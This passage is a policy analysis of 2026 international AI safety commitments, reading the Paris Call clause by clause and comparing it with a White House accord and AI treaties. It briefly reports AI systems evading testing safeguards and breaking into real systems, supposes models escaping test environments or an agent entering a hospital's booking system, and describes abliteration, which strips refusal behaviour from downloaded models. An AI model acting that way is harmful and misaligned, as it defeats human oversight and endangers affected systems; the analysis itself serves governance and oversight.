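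| Synthesia (UK) | AI-generated video | – | – | Signed | – |
| Hugging Face (US) | Platform for sharing models | – | – | Signed | – |
| Amazon (US) | Retail, cloud, some models | Signed | Founder attended | – | – |
| Zhipu AI (China) | Language models | Signed | – | – | – |
| IBM, Inflection AI (US); G42, Technology Innovation Institute (UAE); Naver, Samsung (South Korea) | Various | Signed | – | – | – |
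| **Companies listed** | | **16** | **6** | **10** | **5 named** |

Fourteen companies signed the accord or the Paris Call in the autumn of 2026, but only Anthropic and OpenAI signed both. They are also the only companies that appear in all four columns. Google signed at the White House but was not on the first Paris list. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, went to the White House but did not sign, and the company later signed in Paris.

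The two autumn lists also differ in what the companies do. Five of the six companies on the accord train frontier models, and the sixth, Nvidia, sells most of the chips they use. On the Paris list, only OpenAI and Anthropic are clearly at the frontier, while Microsoft and Mistral AI are debatable cases. The others give up less by signing, because the Call emphasizes cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, and their products are less likely to pose those risks. Synthesia, for example, makes videos with artificial presenters, which raise little concern of this kind.

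France also seems to have included the smaller companies so that the Paris list would have at least one company from every G7 country. Only two G7 governments signed. Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia represent Germany, Italy, Japan and Britain, whose governments had not endorsed the text when Canada published its list. The companies cannot replace those governments, which would have to supply the testing institutes and the laws, but their signatures might help France's case for reopening the subject in the G7.

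Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese developer among the original Seoul signatories. Two more, 01.AI and MiniMax, joined later, as did Nvidia. No Chinese developer signed the accord or the Paris Call, and none is among the companies named for Dumfries House. These absences don't show that Chinese developers refuse to sign public statements. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Endorsement of the Oct 2025 Superintelligence Statement* (2025) looked at eight leading developers' support for a public appeal to halt work on superintelligence until it is safe and has public backing. Z.ai's Peng Zhang was the only one of their chief executives to sign. A few staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed, but none of those companies' leaders did.

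Z.ai's founder, Jie Tang, is also listed among the *Individual Signatories* of the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a September 2025 appeal to governments. Z.ai, at least, might therefore have accepted an invitation to Paris. But France had designed its platform for democracies, and there is no public sign that it invited the company.

### Why companies sign

After the shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, predictability is the reason to sign that should matter most to developers. The Élysée's copy of the Paris Call lists a "clear, understandable, and predictable regulatory framework" first among the points of consensus. The governments also promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders, partly to give companies legal certainty. This could be worth a good deal to a developer that sells in thirty countries, and it is one of the few points on which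 companies get something in return.

Reputation matters too. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg stressed at the White House the need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has suggested that even being tested is "a pretty nice, prestige kind of asset to have", because only important models qualify. Appearing on the same list presumably benefits a small company like Domyn more than it benefits OpenAI.

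Some companies hope shared commitments will bind their rivals. If Anthropic alone held a model back for three months of testing, its customers could go to OpenAI or Google. When Google DeepMind backed the Seoul commitments, its general counsel, Tom Lue, said they would help establish best practices "among leading developers". By the end of November 2026, the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic wanted to go much further. *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, with each developer proving its safeguards before crossing the next threshold. Anthropic's Dario Amodei wrote, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

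The Paris Call is of little use to a company with this motive, because Google, Meta and xAI did not sign it. The accord covers those three but no Chinese developer. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both anyway, which suggests that they either expected the promises to be easy to keep or wanted the goodwill of both the US and French governments.

Market access is a weaker reason to sign so far, because no government has made signing any of these texts a condition of selling a model. But OpenAI had argued at Evian that common standards could secure countries' continued access to American models, and a company that expects such a condition has reason to sign early. Signing the accord may also have seemed prudent to companies whose products the Commerce Department could switch off, as it had done to Anthropic three months before.

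Companies' stated motives for signing deserve some caution. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, said at the launch of the Dumfries House Principles that companies have a duty to let safety set the pace and to keep humans in control, according to Kommersant's *Nvidia, Google и Microsoft согласовали десять принципов развития ИИ*. He may well mean it, but a company signing only for publicity would say the same.

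### Why companies stay away

BetaKit noticed that Google and Meta were absent from the Paris Call, and neither company seems to have explained why. Google is unlikely to object to international texts in general. It signed at Seoul and at Dumfries House, and three weeks after the Paris meeting Hassabis endorsed Burnham's proposal for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. Google may have lacked time. France sent at least some invitations only a few days ahead, and a company with so many products and lawsuits would need longer to clear a promise about liability and outside testing. The Call is still open, so Google could sign later.

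When Meta declined to sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the code created legal uncertainties for developers and went beyond the law. A similar worry could apply to the Paris Call, since a signature might later be used as evidence of what a careful developer ought to have done. But this is a guess, and Meta did sign the accord, which could be used in the same way.

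The US government did not sign, but it evidently did not forbid companies from signing, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft did so without any visible punishment. Google and Meta might still have followed the government's lead out of caution.

The missing signatures at the White House are no better explained. Microsoft cannot have objected to oversight as such, because it signed in Paris and its head of AI, Mustafa Suleyman, has said that "there is no path forward without regulation". Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended, but he is no longer its chief executive, so he may not have been the right person to sign for it. The heads of the chipmaker AMD and the data software company Palantir also attended without signing. The four layers are for companies that train and deploy frontier models, which is not the main business of either.

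### Three rival labs, three institutions

In mid-2026 the heads of the three leading American developers each proposed a lasting institution. Hassabis published the most detailed plan in July. He proposed a standards body that developers would fund and the government would oversee, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that polices American stockbrokers. According to TechCentral, independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and the open-source community. The body would test models for deception and for dangerous abilities in cyberattacks and biology.

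In a *Financial Times* article in July, Altman repeated the call he had made at Evian for an international forum led by the United States. Amodei wanted a federal agency with statutory power to block unsafe models, like the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft.

Under Hassabis's plan, developers could at first choose whether to share a frontier model with the standards body up to 30 days before release. Once the body's tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them to enter the US market. The plan covers open and closed frontier models from any country, but exempts start-ups and academic systems.

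Altman's forum would influence the Canadian government, which would accept common standards partly to keep its access to American models. Amodei's agency could forbid a model's release in the United States but not in Canada. However, national aviation authorities often accept each other's aircraft certificates under bilateral agreements, and AI agencies could similarly accept each other's decisions about models if several countries had such an agency.

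The proposals are partly compatible, since a national body could run the tests while an international forum agreed on which tests to run. Altman and Nadella supported Hassabis's plan, and Elon Musk of xAI called it "certainly a good starting point for discussions". The main disagreement is over who can refuse approval. Amodei wanted a public authority to have that power from the beginning, while Hassabis would start with voluntary tests and make them compulsory later.

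Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, doubts that the voluntary stage would work. He compares it with two international bodies, the Basel committee on banking and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering. He thinks they succeeded because ignoring them carried real penalties. Neither was created by a treaty, so his examples also show that standards can be enforced without one. Foreign banks avoid doing business with countries on the task force's blacklist. A country or company that failed an AI standards body's tests would need to face a similar penalty, most obviously exclusion from the US market.

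That penalty has limits, because Z.ai published its latest model for anyone to download, and no authority can recall a model after that. A standards body would not have prevented the June order either, because the US government could still use its export powers outside the agreed process. TechCentral, a South African publication, adds that no African government would have a say in a body that decided which models reached African markets. Altman's forum looks better than the other two on this point, though an American-led club of democracies would leave out many of the same countries.

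By 30 November Hassabis had also backed Burnham's international agreement. Amodei had added detail to his plan for American law, suggesting that Congress consider independent audits, evaluators working inside the labs, and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. Under his plan, the government could block training as well as releases.

### The charge of regulatory capture

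David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called Amodei's latest plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules in its own favour. He argues that large developers can absorb fixed costs that small ones can't. To illustrate with invented numbers, an audit regime that costs $20 million a year would take 0.1 percent of the revenue of a developer that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of a start-up that earns $40 million. Sacks also said the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses now build for themselves.

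This is a serious objection to some designs. The usual answer is to exempt small developers, as Hassabis proposed. VandeHei and Allen report that AI safety advocates reply differently, pointing out that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that people can download and modify until few safeguards remain. An exemption for small companies would also cover some of these models. A better threshold would be based on what a model can do. A bookkeeping model would be exempt after a quick first check, whoever built it, while a model that could help make a pathogen would still be covered.

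Some of Amodei's proposals would also be odd choices if Anthropic only wanted to hurt its smaller competitors. A pause between generations of models would mainly affect developers at the frontier, including Anthropic, which says it recently delayed early training of its next model by six weeks. However, a pause for everyone would partly preserve the lead of whoever is ahead. The mandatory audits fit Sacks's charge better than the pause does.

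The strongest evidence against regulatory capture is that twenty governments asked for mandatory testing in September, and most of them host no frontier developer that could profit from it. Their support is hard to explain as a favour to Anthropic, though it does not make every version of mandatory testing good. Sacks is not disinterested either, since he is a technology investor. A rule can benefit its sponsor and still be worth having, so each rule should probably be judged by who would pay for it and what danger it would reduce.

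Capture could also happen less visibly, through expertise and money. A standards body that is funded by developers' fees and hires their former employees may come to share their view of testing. Wheeler similarly argues that a process confined to the companies solves their problems while governments get credit for acting. Hassabis's independent board majority is a partial defence, depending on who appoints it.

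Co-signing gives companies some influence over the text, because governments that want OpenAI's signature cannot include much that OpenAI would refuse. The Hiroshima negotiators avoided this by keeping companies out of the drafting.

### What civil society signatories add

Four organisations signed the Paris Call alongside the governments and companies. LawZero is a non-profit research group founded by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who attended the meeting. SaferAI, based in France, rates how well developers manage risk. AI Safety Connect organises meetings between governments and safety specialists, and Ifri is a French think tank on international relations.

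These groups have no frontier models to restrain, but they can offer skilled people who do not work for a developer and can say publicly when a promise is not being followed up. A signature makes such a complaint harder to dismiss, because the group accepted the same text. It also lends the companies some credibility, which they might not deserve. SaferAI is in a slightly delicate position, since it rates some of the companies it signed with. Its managing director and its founder had both signed the Red Lines appeal a year earlier, so the group evidently sees no conflict between demanding firm limits and accepting a weaker text in the meantime.

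*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that another French group, CeSIA, said the Call lacks teeth. CeSIA helped organise the Red Lines appeal and is not among the Call's first signatories. A coalition probably benefits from having critics both inside and outside it. Those inside may learn more about how the work is going, while those outside have less reason to soften their criticism because they have no share in the coalition's success.

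### What rivals may agree on

Competition law limits what companies can promise each other. In the United States, the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and the other G7 countries and the EU have similar laws. Developers can usually agree on a common test for biological risks without breaking these laws, particularly if any company can use the test. If they agree among themselves to hold back new models for three months, a regulator may treat them as a cartel, because customers lose a choice that competition would have given them.

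Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. An American engineers' association told its members not to compete on price, arguing that cheap bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in 1978. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust beyond what the law required. The carmakers had discussed the technology at regular technical meetings. The White House signatories have also promised to meet regularly, so their lawyers will presumably want an agenda and minutes for each meeting.

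The late-November proposals go much further than common tests. A private agreement among OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to cap the intelligence of their models would restrict the quality of what they sell, however sensible the reason. If Congress imposed the same cap, each company would only be obeying the law. Developers that want a slowdown therefore have a practical reason to ask for legislation, besides the fear that rivals will cheat. American courts have held since 1940 that a government's informal approval does not legalise a cartel, so Trump's signature on the accord does not exempt such an agreement from antitrust law.

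The Paris Call carries less antitrust risk because each developer's main promises concern its own models. Sharing warnings needs more care. Companies can usually tell each other how an attack works, and in 2015 the US Congress exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law. But an incident report may also reveal when a developer plans to release its next model, or what that model can do. Developers could avoid most of this risk by reporting to an AI security institute, which would warn the others and leave out the commercial details.

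## Writing the commitments: the Paris Call read clause by clause

The Paris Call has fewer than 1,000 words. It opens with a preamble and then makes three commitments: a common framework for evaluating models, responsibility according to each party's role, and the sharing of warnings. The verb in each sentence mostly determines how much that sentence requires.

"Commit to" introduces a promise. "Recognize" means only that the signatories agree something is true or useful, without promising to act on it. "Would" and "could" describe what a later arrangement might contain. In the copy on Government.nl, the signatories "commit" to something five times and "are committed" to something four times. "Are committed" can describe an attitude rather than a promise, but the difference may only be due to translation, since the Élysée also published the Call in French. "Recognize" introduces four more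 passages, including the ones on incident reporting and liability.

The signatories want "immediate" results and "timely" information, but no clause sets a deadline.

| Subject | Who acts | Operative words | What an outsider could look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation framework | All signatories | "are committed to establishing" | A published framework and a list of its users |
| Evaluation findings | All signatories | "agree to publish" | A public website with results in one format |
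| National safety standards | All signatories | "commit to ensure strict compliance" | The standards and an authority's findings |
| Disclosure of abilities and risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | A report on each model |
| Independent evaluation | Developers | commit to "support", "where appropriate" | The evaluator's name, dates and level of access |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" | A drill with an outside witness |
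| Removal of safeguards | Developers | "acknowledge the risk" | Nothing specific |
| Internal governance | Developers | "are committed to working on" | A published structure with named people |
| Liability | Governments | "recognize the need" | A draft law |
| Incident information | All signatories | "recognize the value" | Published figures on incidents |
| Whistleblower channels | Governments | "commit to offer" | An address to write to and a ban on retaliation |

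### A common framework and a public repository

A framework for evaluating models would normally list dangers, tests for each danger, and rules for what a developer does after a bad result. The signatories agreed on the main dangers: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; and models that escape human control. They left the tests for later and set no rules for bad results. Stanciuc points out that the Call has no shared risk limits. If two developers ran the same test on equally dangerous models, one could release its model and the other could hold back without either breaking the Call.

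Governments, researchers and developers share responsibility for the framework, so it will be hard to blame any one of them if it never appears. The signatories recognise the role that an existing network of AI security institutes can play, but they give it no task.

The promise to publish findings is more useful. The signatories agreed to use a standardised format and create a shared public repository, which "could" hold testing protocols, benchmarks, risk assessments and the results of stress tests. Global News suggests that this would be clearer than the cryptic warnings AI companies often give about their own models.

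The format matters because developers can report the same capability as very different scores. Suppose a model breaks into a test network in 30 percent of attempts. One developer reports 30 percent. Another gives an identical model ten independent attempts, counts at least one success as a pass, and reports 97 percent (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Both figures are accurate, but a reader would think the second model was far more dangerous.

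The signatories promised to publish only "non-sensitive" findings but did not settle who decides what is sensitive. Some results have to stay secret, but a developer that classifies its own results could hide the embarrassing ones. One remedy would be to list every evaluation in the repository with its date and subject, and to give a reason for each result withheld. Readers would then notice if a company withheld nine results out of ten. The repository also has no host yet, so somebody has to volunteer to run it before anyone can publish there.

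### What developers promised

Developers commit to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. ABC Color, summarising the Élysée's communiqué, writes that developers will inform the public, but the clause in the Call does not specify an audience, so a confidential report to a regulator might satisfy it. The clause also covers only "known risks", so a company that runs fewer tests has less to disclose.

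The promise on outside testing has the most qualifications. Developers will support evaluation by qualified independent experts "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, later in the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". Proportionality is sensible, since a model that sharpens photographs does not need testing by outside biologists. The reference to existing arrangements is more worrying, because a developer that already lets one institute test its models for a week could claim to have kept the promise without changing anything. The clause also does not require testing before release or specify how much access evaluators get.

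A separate, much stronger sentence commits all signatories to ensure strict compliance with national safety standards, with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation", and without the qualifier "where appropriate". The two passages are hard to reconcile. Lawyers often let a specific provision prevail over a general one, which would favour the weaker wording here. The stronger sentence also requires nothing in a country without such standards.

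The shutdown clause is probably the companies' firmest promise. Developers commit to implement mechanisms to shut down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Covering those stages matters because a model can cause harm before release, and testing it first doesn't help much if it escapes during the test. The September signatories had already noted, in the copy published by the President of the Republic of Finland, that AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems.

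But developers promised only to have the mechanism, and no event obliges them to use it. The clause's bracketed examples include "restrictions" and "pauses", so a company might count a limit on what a model may do as its fail-safe. An outsider could tell whether a mechanism works only by watching someone use it.

"Within their control" also excludes models that people have downloaded. The Call covers these in a weaker clause on removing safeguards, which mentions abliteration. In this technique, someone with a copy of a model compares its internal activity on requests it refuses with its activity on harmless ones, finds the pattern associated with refusal, and edits the model to suppress it. The model then answers many requests it would have refused. Developers acknowledge this risk and the importance of addressing it while preserving the benefits of open-weight models, which anyone can download.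 They do not promise to act, and it isn't obvious what they could promise, short of not publishing the most capable models.

On internal governance, developers recognise the importance of continuous risk management, real-time monitoring and reporting lines that protect their own researchers. They commit to "working on" a clear structure with independent oversight, which a company can do for years without finishing. The White House accord sets a deadline for independent board committees, which is much easier to check.

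### What governments promised

The whistleblower clause is the clearest promise from governments. They commit to offering "secure and confidential channels" through which employees and others can raise concerns about systemic risks. People who report on reasonable grounds should not have to fear legal or professional retaliation. A 2019 EU directive already requires France, Finland and the Netherlands to protect many kinds of whistleblowers.

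Most employees of the leading developers work in the United States, which did not sign. An engineer in San Francisco could report a dangerous model to a Canadian channel. The channel could keep her name secret, but Canada could not stop her employer from firing her or suing her for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A California law has protected such staff since January 2026, but only for reports made inside the company or to American authorities.

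ABC Color's summary makes the Call's liability clause sound stronger than it is. It reports that policymakers committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage. In the Call, they only "recognize the need to ensure" that legal frameworks do so, including when harm crosses borders.

Suppose a criminal in one country uses an American model, running on servers in Finland, to shut down a hospital in Rotterdam. The hospital would want to know which country's courts can hear its claim, whether it has to prove that the developer was careless, and whether damages are capped. The Call does not settle any of these questions. Its stated purposes are to protect the people affected and to give companies legal certainty, and these can conflict. A low cap on damages would give companies certainty but leave the hospital paying for most of its losses.

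### Rewriting the incident clause

Under the third commitment, all the signatories "are committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems", but the wording does not require anyone to report anything. The signatories recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements to classify incidents in the same way and share timely information about serious ones. They also see value in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help.

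The following version is an illustration and comes from no official draft:

> A developer shall notify the French contact point within 24 hours of learning that its model has entered a computer system without the owner's permission or has kept running after a command to stop. By the same deadline, it shall also notify the contact point of every other signatory state with an affected system. The notice shall state when the developer learned of the incident, which model and systems are involved, and any known way to block the model. Each contact point shall log every notice and publish each January how many it received and how many were late.

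Either of two events that an engineer can recognise triggers a notification. It is due to the contact points within 24 hours, and the log serves as the record.

Suppose an AI agent enters a Dutch hospital's booking system at 2 a.m. on a Monday and the developer's staff detect it at 9 a.m. The Dutch and French contact points must have the notice by 9 a.m. on Tuesday. If the hospital discovers the intrusion itself a week later and the Dutch log contains no notice, either the developer broke its promise or it did not know what its model was doing.

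The rewritten clause gives more time to a company that monitors its models badly, because the clock starts only when the developer learns of the incident. Adding "or should have learned" would close that gap but would invite legal disputes over what the developer should have known. The clause is also narrower than the original, which includes "precursor signals" of serious harm, such as a model that repeatedly looks for a way out of its test environment without finding one. A drafter could keep the vague original sentence for those cases and add the precise one beside it.

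Deadlines like this already exist elsewhere. EU cybersecurity rules require operators of many essential services to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their models. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Cohere and Domyn signed that code, so at least six of the ten companies in Paris had already agreed to a reporting deadline. The comparison is not quite fair, because the EU code is backed by a binding law and signing it made compliance with that law easier.

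### From the Call for Control to the Paris Call

The Call for Control, which twenty states published in September, demands that companies test models before release, that governments coordinate standards and share incident reports, and that UN members explore creating an international institution.

| Subject | Call for Control, 21 September | Paris Call, 9 November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | "mandatory pre-deployment testing" | No requirement to test before release |
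| Outside evaluators | Should get "sufficient access" | Developers support them "where appropriate" |
| Incidents | "shared reporting of serious safety incidents" | Signatories recognise the value of better reporting |
| Help for other countries | Access to scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation | More accessible evaluation methods and results |
| International body | UN members explore creating an institution | Signatories see value in exploring whether a "mechanism would help" |
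| Capability thresholds | The institution could convene states when models cross them | None |
| Shutdown mechanisms | None | Developers commit to them |
| Public repository | None | Signatories agree to create one |
| Whistleblower channels | None | Governments commit to offer them |
| Liability for large-scale harm | None | Governments recognise the need for clarity |

The Paris Call omits testing before release and the capability thresholds, and it reduces the institution to a possible mechanism. Losing the thresholds matters because they would have given governments a reason to meet before an accident. If governments had agreed on a threshold for skill at cyberattacks, for example, a test result above it could have automatically triggered a meeting of ministers. Under the Paris Call, someone has to decide that a result is alarming and then persuade the others.

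The September text is less strict than it looks, though. It calls on companies to develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing, which could mean testing required by law or only by a company's own rules. Its signatories also mostly tell others what to do. In Paris, companies made promises about their own conduct, which they could do only because they signed. A promise from OpenAI that it will be able to shut down its models is worth more than a demand from others that it should be able to.

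The host, the signatories and the companies' role all changed between the two texts, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of any one change or show that the companies removed what they disliked. France did not sign the Call for Control, as Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* noted in its headline, and most of the September signatories were missing in November. Phrases such as "existing practices and arrangements" and "legal certainty" look like the work of company lawyers, but government lawyers write that way too.

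Some evidence suggests that the companies were not responsible for the weak wording. Anthropic's chief executive had wanted a public agency with the power to block unsafe models since the summer, a stricter measure than anything in either text. Haste may also have contributed, because governments with only a few days to approve a text tend to prefer wording that commits them to little.

France, at least, seems to have wanted more than it got. On 30 October its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, joined a video meeting on controlling advanced AI organised by the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister. Afterwards he called for common rules and for mechanisms to ensure that everyone follows them, El Balad reports. The Call, issued ten days later, contained no such mechanism. Drafts from before and after the companies saw the text would show who weakened what, but none seem to be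 public.

### Does the Call lack teeth?

The Red Lines appeal, which the French AI safety group CeSIA helped organise, had urged governments to agree by the end of 2026 on things AI must never do or be used for. The Paris Call came seven weeks before that deadline and contains no such prohibitions. Libnanews reports that the Élysée's communiqué does not mention any sanctions, and BetaKit says it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

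The Call's incident clause would leave developers to judge whether an escaped model warrants a report. OpenAI made a similar judgement months before a shooter killed several people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. It banned the shooter's ChatGPT account but did not tell the police, because it decided that the case did not meet its own threshold for a report. Florian Martin-Bariteau, the Canadian law professor who expects the Call to fail unless regulators follow up, told Global News that anyone who wanted to know how effective the industry's voluntary standards are should talk to the families in Tumbler Ridge.

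Martin-Bariteau also thinks Prime Minister Carney dislikes regulators. If so, a declaration might do some harm by letting a government cite it when people ask for a law. Canada had recently made another voluntary agreement with AI companies, on noise and pollution from data centres.

The obvious defence of the Call is that a first text has to attract signatories. No official seems to have argued this at length, but it fits how the French presidency presented the Call, as a first declaration of its kind that others could still join. A stricter text signed only by France would have changed very little. Once companies have publicly accepted the principle of outside evaluation, they will find it harder to reject a later text that specifies when and how it should happen.

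Voluntary texts sometimes become stricter. The White House accord had no published deadlines when Trump and six executives signed it in September, but the companies reportedly accepted some about two months later. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required countries to halve their use of the main ozone-damaging chemicals, and by 1990 they had agreed to phase them out entirely. But a White House task force was responsible for revisiting the accord, and the protocol required regular scientific reviews. The Paris signatories did not schedule a review or a second meeting.

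The word "first" is also becoming less convincing, because governments have been writing introductory texts since Bletchley in 2023. After the Paris summit of February 2025, Olson, in *Paris AI summit’s pinky promises aren’t enough to keep us safe*, asked for a deadline for binding international laws and for clear capability thresholds that would trigger further audits. The Paris Call, 21 months later, has neither, though it covers safety better than the 2025 statement, which was mostly about economic opportunities.

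The defence is more convincing for some omissions than for others. Penalties would have driven signatories away, and a declaration is a poor place for them anyway. But Norway and Microsoft would probably still have signed if the text had named a host for the repository or a date for the next meeting.

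## Choosing between a declaration and a treaty

A treaty is the obvious remedy for a declaration that cannot be enforced. Two treaties on AI have opened for signature since 2024, though neither is mainly about frontier models. The Council of Europe's convention protects human rights, and a Chinese-led agreement creates an organisation in Shanghai. The European Union has tried an intermediate approach, a voluntary code for companies backed by a law and fines.

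| Question | Paris Call | Council of Europe convention | EU code of practice and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can take part? | Governments, companies, civil society | States and the EU | Companies that supply general-purpose models |
| Form of consent | Endorsement by a leader or executive | Signature, then ratification | Signature for the code; the law needs no consent |
| How does a duty reach a developer? | The developer makes the promise itself | Through each state's laws or other measures | Directly, through EU law |
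| Verification | None arranged | States report to each other; national bodies oversee compliance | The Commission can demand documents and test models |
| Sanctions | Criticism | Complaints between states, plus any national penalties | Fines, or an order to withdraw a model |
| Amendment | A new text and new endorsements | Every party must accept | The code is easier to revise than the law |
| Withdrawal | At any time | A little over three months' notice | A company can leave the code but not the law |
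| After a change of government | The successor can ignore it | The state stays bound until it withdraws | The law stays until EU legislators change it |

### From a treaty to a developer

If the United States ratified a treaty requiring developers to test before release whether each frontier model could help with biological weapons, OpenAI would probably have no new duty right away. American courts often refuse to enforce a treaty domestically until Congress has turned it into a statute. An agency could fine OpenAI for skipping the test only after Congress had passed that statute and the agency had written the detailed rules. If Congress did nothing, the United States, not OpenAI, would be in breach of the treaty. France could complain to Washington, but it could not use the treaty to sue the company.

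The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 shows that this indirect route can work. Its inspectors regularly visit commercial chemical plants because member states passed laws to let them in. But a national law can also weaken the treaty. The law Congress passed in 1998 allowed the president to refuse an inspection that might threaten national security.

Treaties are hard to ratify. The US Senate has to approve a treaty by a two-thirds vote, so 34 of its 100 members can block it. Presidents often avoid this vote by making an executive agreement, which can bind the country internationally but is easier for a successor to abandon.

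Ratifying a treaty gives a commitment only limited protection from a change of government. A new government can drop a declaration without announcing it, whereas it has to leave a treaty publicly and usually after a notice period. Governments can still leave, however. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in January 2026. The national law that carries out a treaty may be harder to undo than the treaty, because a legislature has to repeal it. A president can revoke an executive order without the legislature, as President Trump did with Joe Biden's order on AI on his first day back in office.

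### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 member states, separate from the EU. Its members negotiated the convention for two years with the EU and eleven non-member states, including the United States and the Vatican, according to TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence*. The parties say in the preamble that they hope to extend their cooperation to "other States that share the same values" (Council of Europe, 2024), so countries outside Europe can join.

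By 23 October 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the convention, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*. Canada, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States signed individually. The EU's signature covers France, Germany and Italy in the areas where the EU can act. On paper, the convention therefore has the support of the whole G7, unlike the Paris Call.

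But only the EU had ratified the convention, at a meeting of ministers in Chișinău, Moldova, on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The European Parliament had approved it by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

The convention needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council of Europe members. The EU is not a member. In October, the convention still needed four more ratifications, after which a waiting period of at least three months would apply. If all four had arrived in December 2026, it would have entered into force on 1 April 2027.

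The United States signed during the Biden administration. Until a signatory ratifies, its main duty is to avoid defeating the treaty's purpose, and it can end that duty by announcing that it won't join. The United States did this in 2002 with the treaty that created the International Criminal Court.

A state that joins the convention must apply it to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also "address" the risks from all other companies, either by applying the convention's principles to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". It has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies.

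So far only Norway, Ukraine and the EU have made such declarations. Norway will apply the principles to companies, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the principles through its existing AI Act, so ratifying the convention probably added little to what OpenAI already has to do in Europe. The other signatories can wait until they ratify to make their declarations.

The convention has a broad exemption for national security. A state does not have to apply it to activities that protect its security interests, although these must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence. These exemptions matter because governments often treat the most serious frontier risks as security matters. The US government, for example, tests models for dangerous abilities partly in classified settings and could argue that the convention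 does not cover that work.

Research on systems that are not yet available for use is also exempt, unless the testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The convention would probably cover an AI agent that broke into hospital records during training, since privacy is a human right. It probably would not cover a model that kept looking for a way out of its test environment without finding one.

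The convention does not define a frontier model or set a capability threshold. Its most relevant provision, Article 16, requires states to have measures for assessing and reducing the risks of AI systems, including testing before first use "where appropriate". This goes further on timing than the Paris Call, but both texts use the same qualifier. States must also consider whether to ban or suspend uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights.

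An engineered pandemic would threaten the right to life, so the convention could cover it, but the drafters seem to have been thinking more of discrimination, surveillance and interference in elections. The parties will check on each other through reports to a conference, and each party must send its first within two years of joining. The convention creates no inspectors and no court.

### The World AI Cooperation Organisation

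China proposed the World AI Cooperation Organisation (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and ten African countries (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026), but no G7 or EU country (The Business Times, *Waico*, 2026).

Eight more countries signed two weeks later: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). Georgia had already signed the Council of Europe convention, so a government can evidently sign both. By November WAICO had 38 founding members, about a fifth of the UN's membership.

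China was the first to ratify the agreement creating the World AI Cooperation Organization, according to its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun (La Verità, *La Cina vuole dettare le regole dell'intelligenza artificiale*, 2026). A standing committee of the Chinese legislature made the decision (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). Russia's prime minister, Mikhail Mishustin, then signed a decree accepting the agreement, Vesti.ru reported on 18 November (*Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*, 2026). Unlike the US Senate, neither the Chinese committee nor the Russian cabinet was likely to obstruct its leader.

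It isn't clear whether the agreement has entered into force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* (2026), a report on the Russian trade site Klerk.ru, dates both the agreement and the Russian decree to 26 November 2026, so it may have confused the two. Members have held a first summit in Beijing, according to Tehran Times' *Iran proposes WAICO to establish specialized department on AI ethics*, but governments can meet before a treaty takes effect.

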